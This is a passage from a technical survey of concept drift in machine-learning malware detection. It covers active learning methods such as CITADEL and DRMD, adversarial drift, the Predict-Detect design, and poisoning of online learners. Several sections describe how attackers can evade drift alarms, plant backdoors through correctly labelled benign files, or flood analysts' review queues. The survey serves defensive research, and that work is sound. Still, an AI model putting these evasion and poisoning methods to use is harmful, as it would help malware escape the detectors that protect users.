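CITADEL, which Haque and colleagues introduced in 2025, also learns from the apps that analysts never see. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled app, flipping each feature with a probability of 1% in the weak copy and 5% in the strong one. If the classifier gives the weak copy a label with at least 95% probability, CITADEL trains the classifier to give the strong copy the same label. When the strong copy loses a familiar feature, the classifier has to rely on newer features to reach that label.

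To choose which apps to label, CITADEL adds three rescaled scores: the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, the distance to the nearest labelled app, and the probability of the verdict. With only two classes, a verdict with probability p has a gap of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the gap and the probability are identical after rescaling. The sum therefore counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

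Haque and colleagues tested CITADEL and several earlier methods on four Android datasets. One uses Chen, Ding and Wagner's AndroZoo apps from 2019 to 2021. Another represents apps from LAMDA, the twelve-year collection, by MaMaDroid's features, with 10% malware in most years. The comparison includes MORSE, an earlier method that also learns from unlabelled files. The first figure in each cell is the F1 score with 50 labels a month and the second is the score with 400:

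| Method | APIGraph | AndroZoo | LAMDA | MaMaDroid features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 |
| CADE | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.28 |
| SVM, uncertainty sampling | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.23 |
| Chen, Ding and Wagner | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.30 |
| MORSE, uncertainty sampling | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.36 |
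| CITADEL | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.45 |

CITADEL scored highest throughout, but its lead on APIGraph is small. On AndroZoo, the hierarchical method scored about ten points lower than in its developers' tests, where it scored 0.80 and 0.86. Haque and colleagues excluded the apps used to choose settings from later retraining, which may explain part of the difference.

The large gap on LAMDA needs more caution. With 400 labels, the hierarchical method flagged about 90% of benign apps there and the SVM 92%, although both flagged fewer than 1% on APIGraph and AndroZoo. Based on the yearly counts, classifying every LAMDA app as malicious would give an average F1 of roughly 0.48, higher than either method achieved. Both detectors had evidently stopped working, and the results do not show whether the cause was drift or the researchers' setup. With 400 labels, even CITADEL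 missed 53% of the malware on the MaMaDroid features.

Haque and colleagues also varied how CITADEL chose apps to label. With 400 labels a month on LAMDA, choosing apps at random gave an F1 of 0.36, choosing those with the smallest probability gaps gave 0.76, and using the full rule gave 0.77. On APIGraph, the scores were 0.80, 0.92 and 0.93. Together with Chen, Ding and Wagner's results, this suggests that choosing uncertain apps instead of random ones matters much more than exactly how uncertainty is measured.

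CITADEL is also faster. One round of training and one of retraining on 100,000 apps took it 96 seconds, compared with 2,312 seconds for the hierarchical method.

### Rejection as a third verdict

*DRMD* (2025) combines classification, rejection and labelling in a single decision. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that classifies each app as benign or malicious, or rejects it, and receives a reward based on the outcome. Analysts label the rejected apps, which then serve as new training data.

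A correct verdict earns points and a wrong one loses the same number. Malware counts ten times as much as benign software because it makes up about 10% of the apps, and later apps count more than earlier ones. In month 12, for example, the agent earns 60 points for catching a malicious app and loses 60 for missing it. If it rejects an app it would have misjudged, it earns a tenth of the points it would have lost, here 6. If it rejects an app it would have judged correctly, it loses ten times the points it would have earned, here 600. Some versions also apply a small fixed penalty for every rejection.

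Under these rules, rejecting an app is never the best choice, because giving the opposite verdict always scores better. Reversing the verdict earns 60 points if it was wrong and loses 60 if it was correct, while rejection earns 6 and loses 600 in the same cases. DRMD nevertheless rejected an average of between 80 and 655 apps a month when it had no fixed penalty and did not retrain on the rejected apps. Those rejections must reflect the limits of what the agent had learned, so the points do not directly measure the value of an analyst's time.

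The DRMD paper used two datasets, Transcendent (2014 to 2018) and Hypercube (2021 to 2023), and represented each app by either 10,000 Drebin features or 379 Ramda features. When the agent retrained on the apps it rejected, its AUT was on average 0.12 higher than the best competing classifier's with the same number of labels. Almost all of this gain came from the Ramda features, where the average lead was 0.23, compared with 0.002 for Drebin.

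The agent also did not keep to a labeling budget, requesting from 3 to 947 labels a month depending on the features and the penalty. The researchers therefore added a version with a fixed number of training labels, which used uncertainty sampling to fill any shortfall. With Drebin's features and no fixed penalty, this version beat the best competitor on Hypercube by 0.09 with 50 labels and by 0.11 with 400. On the Transcendent data, it was 0.04 ahead with 50 labels but 0.08 behind with 400.

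The baselines for DRMD were Drebin's linear classifier and two neural networks, not CITADEL or the hierarchical method. The datasets also differ, so DRMD's results cannot be ranked against those in the table above. They show only that combining the decisions can help, especially with a short feature list.

### Confident mistakes

All these methods assume that the files a detector misclassifies will be unfamiliar or classified with low confidence. This is often true of natural drift, since labelling uncertain apps works much better than labelling random ones. But it was not true of Mecor, a ransomware family that spread in June 2014. Both the SVM and the hierarchical classifier missed every Mecor sample that month, and the family accounted for 47% of all the malware they missed.

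Uncertainty sampling selected no Mecor samples, and the SVM's F1 score stayed low for the rest of the year. The pseudo-loss selected some, and the hierarchical classifier's score recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. Comparing an app with its neighbours can therefore reveal some errors that the classifier's probability doesn't show.

Flagging unfamiliar files cannot reveal malware that closely resembles ordinary benign apps. Such a file would have high credibility in Transcendent, a position near the benign centre in CADE and a pseudo-loss close to zero. Like other methods that use pseudo-labels, CITADEL might even train on it as benign. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies deliberate attacks on drift detectors.

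Labelling some files at random would eventually expose these errors, but none of the methods reserves part of its labelling budget for this. Suppose 50 of 10,000 apps a day are malware that the detector confidently calls benign. If analysts spent 10 of their 80 daily reviews on random apps, they would find one of these about every 20 days. This is slow, but the random labels would also give an unbiased estimate of the detector's error rate, which labelling only the most uncertain files cannot provide.

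## Drift that responds to the classifier

Malware can resemble benign software by chance, but an author who tests files against a detector can create the resemblance on purpose. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call the resulting change adversarial drift. Building on work by Barreno and colleagues (2006) and Kantchelian and colleagues (2013), they give it three defining properties:

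1. Only the malicious class changes.
2. The change depends on the deployed classifier, because the attacker studies that classifier before trying to evade it.
3. The attacker aims to defeat the classifier, so the change matters only if the classifier's performance drops.

Malware authors have a reason to change whichever features a detector relies on, such as permissions or API calls. Detector developers therefore have some influence over the adversarial drift they will face, but none over the release of a new Android version.

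### How well the definition fits malware

The first property describes only part of a real stream, because benign software changes too. Molina-Coronado and colleagues found new behaviour more often in benign apps than in malicious ones. Benign developers may also respond to a detector, for example by removing a component that causes false alarms. An alarm for adversarial drift therefore has to distinguish it from harmless change.

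The second property is the hardest to check. A malware author usually faces many antivirus products, and a new version may be a response to all of them or to none. Saul and colleagues point out that routine updates can alter many static features even when the author isn't trying to evade detection, so researchers can rarely tell from stored files why a change was made, as with the Airpush family.

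The third property excludes an attacker's preparation, such as sending a few test files to learn how a detector works. These files hardly affect the detector's accuracy, yet this may be the best time to notice the attack. According to Baqazi's presentation on the paper, *Approaches to Adversarial Drift* by Kantchelian and colleagues uses the term more broadly, to also cover changes that make future evasion easier, which would include poisoning.

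### When retraining cannot help

Retraining works only if the features still distinguish malware from benign software. Kantchelian and colleagues introduced the term "data nullification" for attacks that imitate benign files so closely that the features no longer separate the two.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and their feature vectors come to follow the same distribution as those of the benign apps. An app then has a 10% chance of being malicious whatever its feature vector, so the most accurate classifier classifies every app as benign and catches no malware. More labels do not help, because the labels no longer depend on the features. Analysts have to find new features that separate the two classes.

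Malware has to do harm, so it cannot imitate benign software in every respect, but it only needs to match the features the detector extracts. Some features are much easier to match than others. Saul and colleagues note that an attacker can change static features by adding dummy code, while finding a new way to survive a restart or hide files takes far more work.

A detector that is hard to evade may make nullification more likely, according to *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018). If the detector accepts only files very similar to known benign software, any malware that gets through must also be very similar to benign software, so retraining may not separate the two. Malware that evades a less restrictive detector can remain distinguishable, so a retrained detector can catch it. Sethi and colleagues therefore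 recommend accepting somewhat easier evasion in return for faster recovery. This is a good trade only if the defender notices the attack and retrains quickly.

### Why margin alarms miss careful attackers

MD3 detects drift without labels by counting uncertain verdicts, on the assumption that new malware will produce more of them. In Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments, it uses 50 linear classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features, and counts the files on which they disagree. If an attacker changes only a few features, the classifiers that rely on other features still classify the file as malicious, so disagreement rises and MD3 raises an alarm.

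A careful attacker can avoid triggering MD3. Sethi and Kantardzic simulate one who sends test files to the detector, records which ones pass and trains a similar group of classifiers on the results. The attacker then keeps only the candidates that these classifiers accept with at least 80% confidence. These files differ from the original malware in many features at once, so nearly all the defender's classifiers label them benign. The number of uncertain verdicts does not rise, so MD3 does not signal drift.

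An attacker who stops at the first version that evades the classifier would be easier to notice, because that version would probably still score inside the margin that MD3 monitors. How well margin alarms work therefore depends on how much effort malware authors put into evasion.

### The Predict-Detect design

Sethi and Kantardzic's alternative, Predict-Detect, keeps attackers from learning about some of the informative features. In their example, each file has two features, which are both 1 in legitimate files and both 0 in malicious ones. If the classifier uses both features, an attacker can learn from its verdicts that both matter and send a malicious file with both set to 1, which no classifier can tell from a legitimate file.

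If the classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1). The attacker learns that the first feature must be 1, but cannot learn from any number of test files that the second one matters. An attacker who changes only what seems necessary sends (1, 0). The attack succeeds, but a second classifier that uses only the second feature still detects the file.

The full design works as follows:

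1. Developers rank the features by how well each one separates the classes, then deal them out in turn to two sets so that both contain useful features.
2. They train one model on each set. The visible model gives all the verdicts, while the hidden model never affects what a user or attacker sees.
3. The system tracks how often the two models disagree, giving more weight to recent files. It compares this rate with the rate on the training data.
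4. If the rate differs from normal by more than three standard deviations, analysts label a batch of new files.
5. If accuracy on that batch has also fallen by more than three standard deviations, developers retrain both models. If not, they keep the old ones.

After an attack, developers can keep the same two sets of features or divide the features again. A new division adapts better to changes in which features are useful, but it moves some hidden features into the visible model. An attacker who returns repeatedly could eventually learn about all the features.

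The alarm sounds sooner when malware is more common. Suppose the models normally disagree on 2% of files, and the alarm sounds when average disagreement over roughly the last 500 files reaches 5%. All malware then starts to evade the visible model but not the hidden one. If half of all files are malicious, the average reaches 5% after about 32 files. With 10% malware, it takes about 180 files. With 1%, disagreement levels off at about 3%, so the alarm is unlikely to sound unless its threshold is lower.

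### Results against simulated attacks

None of the four datasets in the main experiments contained malware. One was artificial, and the others contained mouse movements from humans and bots, features of phishing and legitimate web pages, and handwritten digits (0 and 8). From each, Sethi and Kantardzic built a stream of 20,000 examples, half of them malicious. The simulated attacker began testing the classifier after 1,000 examples and attacked after 10,000. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream, using the version of Predict-Detect that divides the features again after an attack:

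| Data | No updates | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Every label available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

MD3 raised no alarm on any of the four streams, so it did no better than a classifier without updates. Predict-Detect detected every attack and needed labels for 2.5% of the examples. When the attacker returned five times in a stream of 100,000 examples, Predict-Detect detected all five attacks on every dataset with 5% of the labels. Keeping the original feature sets required between 5% and 7% of the labels. MD3 missed every attack on two datasets and raised two alarms on each of the others.

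The share of examples that need labels stays low only when attacks are rare. In the longer streams, an attack came every 20,000 examples and each alarm required 1,000 labels, so 5% of the examples had to be labelled. If attacks came every 5,000 examples, the share would rise to 20%. A company that can review 80 examples a day would also need more than 12 days to label each batch of 1,000.

Analysts can get by with labelling fewer files if they concentrate on those where the models disagree. In a test on the artificial data with 5% malicious examples, analysts could label only 25 of the 500 examples collected after an alarm. Choosing them at random gave an F1 score of 0.66, and 4% of the labelled examples were malicious. When up to half the labels went to examples on which the models disagreed, the score was 0.84 and 48% were malicious. Labelling these disagreements is useful because they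 include malware that the visible model confidently accepts, which uncertainty sampling would miss.

### Would Predict-Detect work for malware?

Predict-Detect needs features redundant enough that two separate sets can each support a good classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic found this redundancy in several security datasets. When they split the features of a spam collection in two, accuracy fell from 96.2% to no less than 95.9%, although for web pages it fell from 96.3% to 92.1%. Android apps probably have enough redundancy too, since Chen and colleagues' detector still worked well when only about a tenth of its original features remained in use.

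The assumption that attackers learn only from the detector's verdicts is more doubtful. Anyone can download benign apps and malware samples, train a classifier on them and see which features matter. In the two-feature example, an attacker with one legitimate file could copy both values. An attacker with similar training data could also repeat the ranking and work out how the defender divided the features.

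A single change to a program can also affect both models. If a malware author encrypts the code, strings disappear from both the visible and hidden feature sets. Both models may then classify the file as benign, and their agreement would prevent an alarm. Sethi and Kantardzic recognise that related features can change together and suggest more careful ways to divide them, but their attacks did not have to produce working programs. The attacks created new points in the feature space by combining and slightly altering points that had passed the classifier.

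The legitimate examples came from the same fixed pool throughout each stream. This matches the first property of adversarial drift but leaves out changes in legitimate apps, an important source of false alarms. If many developers adopted an advertising library whose strings mostly belonged to one model, the two models could start to disagree about legitimate apps. Analysts would then have to label a batch to discover that the alarm was false.

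### Do malware authors react to detectors?

The best direct evidence comes from files that malware authors submitted to Anubis, a public analysis sandbox. *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) examined 32 million submissions to Anubis from 2006 to 2013. The researchers removed bulk submissions, packed programs and files that Symantec or VirusTotal had already seen elsewhere, then grouped very similar files submitted within a week of each other, which could be successive versions of a program in development.

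An expert labelled 157 groups by hand, and a classifier trained on them flagged 3,038 groups as likely cases of development. Antivirus products classified 1,474 of the flagged groups as malicious, including 1,082 trojans. Many of the others contained small programs that collected information about the sandbox. The researchers checked 20 randomly chosen flagged groups and found no mistakes.

In one case, an author compiled a trojan and submitted it to the Anubis sandbox 20 seconds later. Less than seven minutes after that, the author submitted a second version that also measured how long certain operations took. Anubis slowed programs down, so the trojan could recognise the sandbox and exit before doing anything suspicious. Eight minutes later, the author submitted a third version with an adjusted time limit.

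The study is good evidence that some malware authors test their work against defenders' tools and change it in response. It doesn't show how many do so, because it left out packed programs and had no data on private tests. It also doesn't show that these authors studied a machine learning classifier. Saul and colleagues cite the study for the broader claim that malware developers often check their code against public scanners and revise it until none of them detects it.

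Some malware responds to a sandbox with decoy behaviour rather than just staying inactive. *Duping the machine* (Wyke, 2015) describes samples that drop dummy files, contact false addresses or reveal misleading settings. A detector trained on reports from these sandbox runs could learn the decoys instead of the real behaviour.

In a keynote, Cavallaro (2023) stated the general view that new detection systems trigger an immediate response, which shifts the data. The sandbox cases make this plausible, but a response to a sandbox is not necessarily a response to the classifier that uses its reports.

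### Are simpler methods enough?

Malware authors may not need to study any particular classifier. *Custom packer defeats multiple automation systems* (Virus Bulletin, 2015) describes a packer that hid a malicious program from several well-known automated analysis systems by running it only on a real machine with a human user. Such techniques are often part of the packer rather than the malware inside it, so many malware authors can use them without knowing how a detector works. Raff and colleagues similarly argued that malware authors can get what they want without attacking the model.

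In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks on a classifier resemble the malware that later appears. They worked mainly at the antivirus company Avast and used two collections of Windows files, the public EMBER data from 2018 and 3.7 million files that Avast received in the second half of 2019. They expected malware authors to make small, easy changes that break the simple patterns many antivirus products look for.

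For each period, they trained a neural network on recent files and tested it on the next month or week. One version also learned from adversarial examples, made by altering the feature vectors of malware. Another used generative adversarial networks, which learned how each malware family had changed in the past and applied similar changes to recent samples. For comparison, a third version received real malware from the test period, which would be impossible in practice. The table gives the average change in recall for the 21 families in each collection that changed most, with a target false positive rate of 1%:

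| Added to the training data | EMBER, 2018 | Avast, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | −0.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Predicted family changes | +1.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 points | +7.0 points |

Past changes in malware families predicted future malware better than attacks on the classifier did. The adversarial examples made the network more resistant to the same kind of attack, but real malware rarely resembled them. This fits Bošanský and colleagues' suggestion that much drift comes from families spreading and malware authors copying each other's techniques.

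The result is weaker evidence against adversarial drift than it appears. The people who wrote the 2018 and 2019 malware never faced these networks, so they had no reason to exploit the networks' weaknesses. If they were evading the products in use at the time, their changes would reflect the weaknesses of those products. The experiment shows that adversarial examples against a new classifier don't predict well what malware written to evade other detectors will look like.

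Regular retraining may also be enough in many cases. On the full Avast data, networks retrained every week generally caught over 95% of malware at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, and adding real malware from the test week improved detection only slightly. Networks trained in July and early August caught 60% to 75% by October, though some recovered to over 80% in late November. Weekly updates with correct labels removed most of the drift's effect, whatever its cause.

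Bošanský and colleagues contrast this with an earlier spam study. Over four years, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from 97% to 75%, while a classifier trained to anticipate evasion stayed above 95%. Spammers may respond more directly to filters, since they can reword a message more easily than a malware author can rewrite a program. But Bošanský and colleagues compared their methods with a regularly retrained classifier, which leaves much less room for improvement.

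### The limits of recorded streams

Tests of malware classifiers on timestamped collections, including APIGraph, LAMDA and BODMAS, all use files that existed before researchers trained the classifier, so its verdicts could not have influenced those files. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that existing datasets cannot be used to evaluate adversarial drift, so they simulated it.

Recorded malware still contains responses to older detectors, so a new detector with similar weaknesses will face some of the same evasion. A detector that uses unusual features may do well partly because malware writers had no reason to change those features. Its advantage could shrink if it became widely used. For example, the language-model rules in Trident performed steadily on malware whose writers had never had to evade such rules.

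Recent studies add simulated attacks to recorded data. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) trains substitute models on Android apps in time order, creates adversarial examples against them and tests those examples on other classifiers. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) examine attacks on detectors that adapt to drift, which earlier work had largely neglected. Such tests can identify possible attacks but can't show which ones malware authors would choose.

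An antivirus company could get better evidence by training two equally accurate detectors on different features, deploying one and running the other silently on the same files. If the deployed detector lost recall faster, and the pattern reversed when the company swapped them, the most likely cause would be malware authors adapting to the deployed detector. Predict-Detect already pairs a visible model with a hidden one, as this experiment requires. None of the studies described here ran this comparison on real malware.

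### Faster attacks and slower updates

AI tools could let attackers respond to a detector faster. Saul and colleagues expect malware campaigns to become larger and more sophisticated as attackers gain tools that can automate their work. Their forecast is about malware in general and doesn't show that attackers already use AI to evade classifiers.

A simple calculation shows why speed would matter if they did. Suppose every update lets the detector catch all existing versions of a malicious program, and the author then needs a fixed time to find a version that passes. That version works until the next update. The share of time during which the malware goes undetected is

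(time between updates − author's reaction time) / time between updates

or zero if the author is slower than the update cycle:

| Author's reaction time | Monthly updates | Weekly updates | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 days | 83% | 29% | 0% |
| 1 day | 97% | 86% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 99.7% | 99% | 92% |

Switching from monthly to weekly updates helps a lot against a malware author who needs five days, but much less against one who needs one day. The author who tested three versions on Anubis in 15 minutes was faster than any schedule in the table, at least against a sandbox.

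The calculation overstates how well the defender would do, because the detector can learn from a new version only after someone has labelled it. Detection took 135 days on average for the malicious programs in the Anubis study, according to Graziano and colleagues' presentation slides. With delays that long, retraining daily instead of weekly would make little difference. The defender would gain more from finding and labelling new malware sooner, or from using features that take malware authors longer to change.

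## Attacks on drift detectors and on updates

A detector that learns from new files also learns from files that malware authors send it. Attackers can evade the current classifier, or they can poison the training data so that the next version makes errors. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe three ways poisoned data can harm a classifier that adapts to drift. A false alarm can make it adapt to a change that never happened. Contradictory examples can slow its adaptation to a real change. Files that look new and informative can use up analysts' time, even if the analysts recognise every one as fake. If a company reviews the 80 most unusual files each day, an attacker can fill the whole review by submitting 80 files that are more unusual than the rest.

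### Isolated errors and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk divide poisoning of data streams into two types. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker adds individual corrupted examples, with wrong labels or altered features. These form no pattern, so they are unlikely to cause a false alarm, but they can obscure a real change. Outlier filters may remove them if there are only a few. In concept-based poisoning, the false examples resemble each other, as the members of a new malware family would. Outlier filters tend to miss such a group, and a drift detector may raise an alarm and trigger retraining on it. The attacker must know the real data well to create such a group.

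To resist both types, Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed version. It works on small batches of labelled examples:

1. The network reconstructs each example and its label, and the detector measures the error.
2. The detector averages the errors over the batch and calculates the trend across recent batches.
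3. A statistical test checks whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one. If it does not, the detector signals drift.

The network itself has two added protections, a robust training method that limits how far extreme examples can move its weights and a noise model that lets the network ignore input features that look corrupted.

The tests used 12 streams of one to ten million examples. Two of them contained network attacks, but none contained malware files. Korycki and Krawczyk either gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. They compared their method with five standard drift detectors, including EDDM, all paired with the same type of decision tree. The new detector ranked first on every stream under both attacks, while the best of the others had an average rank of about 3. It also ranked first when only 5%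 to 30% of the examples had labels. (The ranks are more reliable than the robustness scores behind them, because the published formula makes low scores good and the tables treat high scores as good.)

False concepts did more damage than isolated errors. A hundred false concepts contain 25,000 examples in total, at most 2.5% of a stream, yet with the standard detectors the trees ended up worse than random guessing. Without the robust training method and the noise model, the Boltzmann machine was only slightly better than the standard detectors. The robust training method helped more against isolated errors, and the noise model more against false concepts.

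These attacks were fairly crude. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish poisoning from random noise, but the random label changes they used are a form of noise, and they did not design the false concepts to defeat their detector. They expect poisoned examples to remain a small part of the stream while real drift grows, but a new malware family also starts small. A group of 250 similar files could be an attack or the first samples of a real family, and a detector that discounts such groups may respond late to the family.

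### Changes that a drift detector cannot see

An attacker may prefer to prevent an alarm. Many label-free drift detectors compare two windows of data, and Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that some of these methods miss certain changes however much data they have. For example, comparing two neighbouring windows of equal length cannot reveal a pattern that repeats once per window. Suppose malware makes up 20% of files at weekends and 5% on weekdays. Every seven-day window contains two weekend days, so if each day has the same number of files, the average is always 9.3%, and comparing one week with the next shows no change.

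Simulations with maximum mean discrepancy matched the theory in all but one case. The blind spots depend on the windows, not on how the method measures the difference between windows. Running several detectors with different windows therefore helps, because a change goes undetected only if all of the detectors miss it.

This seems a smaller risk for malware detection than poisoning. An attacker would have to control the timing of a large part of the stream, and Hinder and colleagues warn that such patterns might be numerically unstable. They also show a use for the blind spots. In a water supply network, a detector with one-week windows ignored the normal difference between weekdays and weekends and mainly detected a leak.

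### Fooling the classifier and the drift detector together

If a system sends the most unusual files to analysts, an attacker must get malware classified as benign and also keep it from looking unusual enough to be reviewed. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks that attempted both at once against a neural network classifier paired with either CADE, which measures a file's distance from the centre of each class, or Transcendent, which measures how typical a file is of its predicted class.

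They trained the systems on Windows files from BODMAS up to September 2019 and on AndroZoo apps from 2019. Analysts could review the 500 most unusual files from a later month and always labeled them correctly. The attacker knew 10% of the training files and used them to train substitute models, hoping that changes that fooled these would also fool the real ones. To keep the malware working, the attacker could add features but not remove them, and for Windows could change only 17 of the 2,381 features. The same set of changes had to work for all the malware.

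In the evasion tests, the attacker applied these changes to malware. In the poisoning tests, the attacker applied them to benign files, which entered the training data with their correct label. The aim was a backdoor: the retrained classifier should work normally except on malware that carries the same changes. The table gives the share of malware that the classifier alone called benign, averaged over 30 runs, for changes designed against a substitute classifier:

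| Attack on the classifier alone | Smallest changes | Largest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, evasion | 77.7% | 100% |
| Windows, poisoning | 85.5% | 100% |
| Android, evasion | 72.1% | 98.9% |
| Android, poisoning | 87.8% | 99.98% |

With the largest changes, the attack succeeded completely on the Windows data using only 100 poisoned files, less than 0.5% of the training files. Correct labels gave almost no protection against this kind of poisoning.

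Once the drift detector CADE was added to the classifier, attacks could become less successful as their changes grew larger. Large changes create combinations of features unlike any in the training data, and CADE's autoencoder places such files far from the benign centre, so analysts see them. Success fell fastest for changes designed only to fool a classifier, which do not account for that distance.

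Transcendent behaved differently because, in these experiments, it measured how far a file lies from a decision boundary. Suppose the autoencoder places files along a line, with the boundary at 0 and malware on the positive side. Benign files are centred on −2, at a median distance of 0.5 and with a median absolute deviation of 0.2. A moderate change moves a malicious file to −1.5, and a large one moves it to −6:

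| Position | CADE score (unusual above 3.5) | Transcendent credibility |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −6 | 17.5 | 1 |

At −6, the file is far from every benign file, so CADE flags it. But it is also farther from the boundary than any benign file, so Transcendent treats it as a perfect example of the benign class. Large changes designed against a classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than large changes designed against an autoencoder. On the Windows data, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal features, because the classifier's training does not force the two classes far apart.

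Adding more poisoned files could also make the attack less successful against CADE, and against Transcendent when it used CADE's autoencoder. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the autoencoder having to reconstruct every training file. Space near the benign centre is too limited for many similar poisoned files, so the autoencoder learns to place files with the attacker's changes farther out. In one setup with a small autoencoder on the Windows data, the average distance of files with these changes from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000.

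That explanation does not cover every case. The paper gives distances for 12 combinations of dataset, autoencoder and substitute model. Between the lowest and highest amounts of poison, the distance rose in seven and fell in five, including all three with the larger autoencoder on the Windows data. A company therefore could not count on an attack failing because it used too much poison.

The results do not show that CADE is safe either, since an attacker could use moderate changes and fewer poisoned files. The review budget was also large, at 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of the Android apps, whereas reviewing 80 out of 10,000 apps a day would cover less than 1%. On the other hand, every file added for retraining was poisoned, while in practice poisoned files would compete with real unusual files for review. The attacker also knew which features the systems used, and the experiments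 changed feature vectors, not the programs themselves. The experiments covered one round of retraining, so they do not show whether a backdoor would survive later updates.

### How far one update can move another file's score

For a passive-aggressive (PA) classifier, the influence of a poisoned file is easy to calculate. An update on file x with label y adds τyx to the weights, so it changes the score of any other file z by

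τy(x·z)

When features record only whether a string is present, the inner product x·z is the number of strings the two files share, so a file that shares none is unaffected.

PA-I never lets τ exceed C. Moving a malicious file's score from 1 to 0, the point at which the classifier stops flagging it, therefore takes at least

1 / (C × (x·z))

updates. If C is 0.01 and each poisoned app shares 20 strings with the malicious one, an update lowers the score by at most 0.2, so the attacker needs at least five updates.

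Copies of a single app would not be enough in this example. Suppose the poisoned app has 100 strings, scores 1 and arrives with the label benign, which gives a loss of 2. PA-I makes two updates with τ = 0.01, which lower the malicious app's score by 0.4 in total. The loss is then zero, so further copies have no effect. Plain PA would lower the score by the same amount in one update with τ = 0.02. The cap therefore halves the damage from one wrong label, but an attacker can cause the other half by sending the file again.

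Correct labels limit the attacker further, because a benign app that the classifier already accepts with a margin of at least 1 causes no update. A benign app that looks malicious does cause an update, which lowers the weights of all its strings, including those it shares with malware. This update is correct for that app but may help malware evade the classifier.

The cap slows useful corrections just as much. Suppose the classifier misses a malicious app with a score of −1, and analysts label relatives that share 20 strings with it. With C = 0.01, they need at least five labels to bring the score to zero and ten to reach a margin of 1. Reducing C to 0.001 raises the attacker's minimum to 50 updates, but analysts also need at least 50 labels to bring the score to zero. In some active learning experiments, 50 labels is the whole monthly budget.

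Scaling the vectors to length 1 has a similar effect. The inner product is then at most 1, so with C = 0.01 the same change takes at least 100 updates, whether the labels are right or wrong.

### Experiments and theory on online learners

Research on poisoning online learners has mostly studied gradient descent, which takes small steps like those of PA-I. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) tested a strong attacker who knows the whole stream and can alter a limited number of examples. On three of the paper's four datasets, including one of spam, attacks that considered the order of the examples did much more damage than attacks that ignored it or just reversed labels.

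Learners whose step size shrinks quickly were the most vulnerable, probably because a few early examples determine most of what they learn. Attacks did more harm when only the final classifier mattered than when the attacker had to cause errors throughout the stream. If the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, the examples that most damaged the final classifier came near the end of the stream.

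This matters for a company that updates a classifier continuously but releases a copy only occasionally. PA's steps do not shrink with time, so the files that arrive just before a release probably need the closest checks. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent weight vectors so that a few examples cannot decide the outcome, but they did not test this. Averaging would also slow the response to real drift.

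Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, found nearly optimal attacks that do not require the attacker to know the later examples or the distribution they come from.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied when common defences work. Limiting the length of feature vectors was the weakest defence, because an attacker could still bring the classifier close to a chosen target with relatively few examples. Correct labelling could stop an attack completely or barely hinder it, depending on whether any correctly labelled examples push the classifier in the attacker's direction. The best defence in their experiments limited how far an example may lie from the centre of its class, measured along the line between the two class centres. In some cases it blocked the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the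 clean examples.

That defence is poorly suited to drift. The class centres it relies on are calculated from clean data and become outdated, and the 20% to 30% of examples it rejects could include much of the new malware. It removes the kind of unusual files that active learning methods such as CADE look for to add to the training set.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also show that the same amount of poison can have very different effects. In both of their theoretical cases, the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and the only defence is a limit on vector length. In the first case, a single feature determines the label, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains only one, so the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.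 Android detectors also use thousands of rare strings, but an app contains many of them at once, so the classifier learns more from each clean label than in the second case.

### When poison looks like real drift

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for limits that no choice of settings could overcome. They studied learners that receive one batch of data after another and balance the loss on the new batch against the distance from their previous weights. PA-I makes the same kind of trade-off for a single file. The question was whether such a learner can be sure of approaching the best possible model:

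| Share of batches poisoned | Poison | Guarantee possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Shifts the data in some direction | No |
| A fixed share | Random noise of unlimited size | No |
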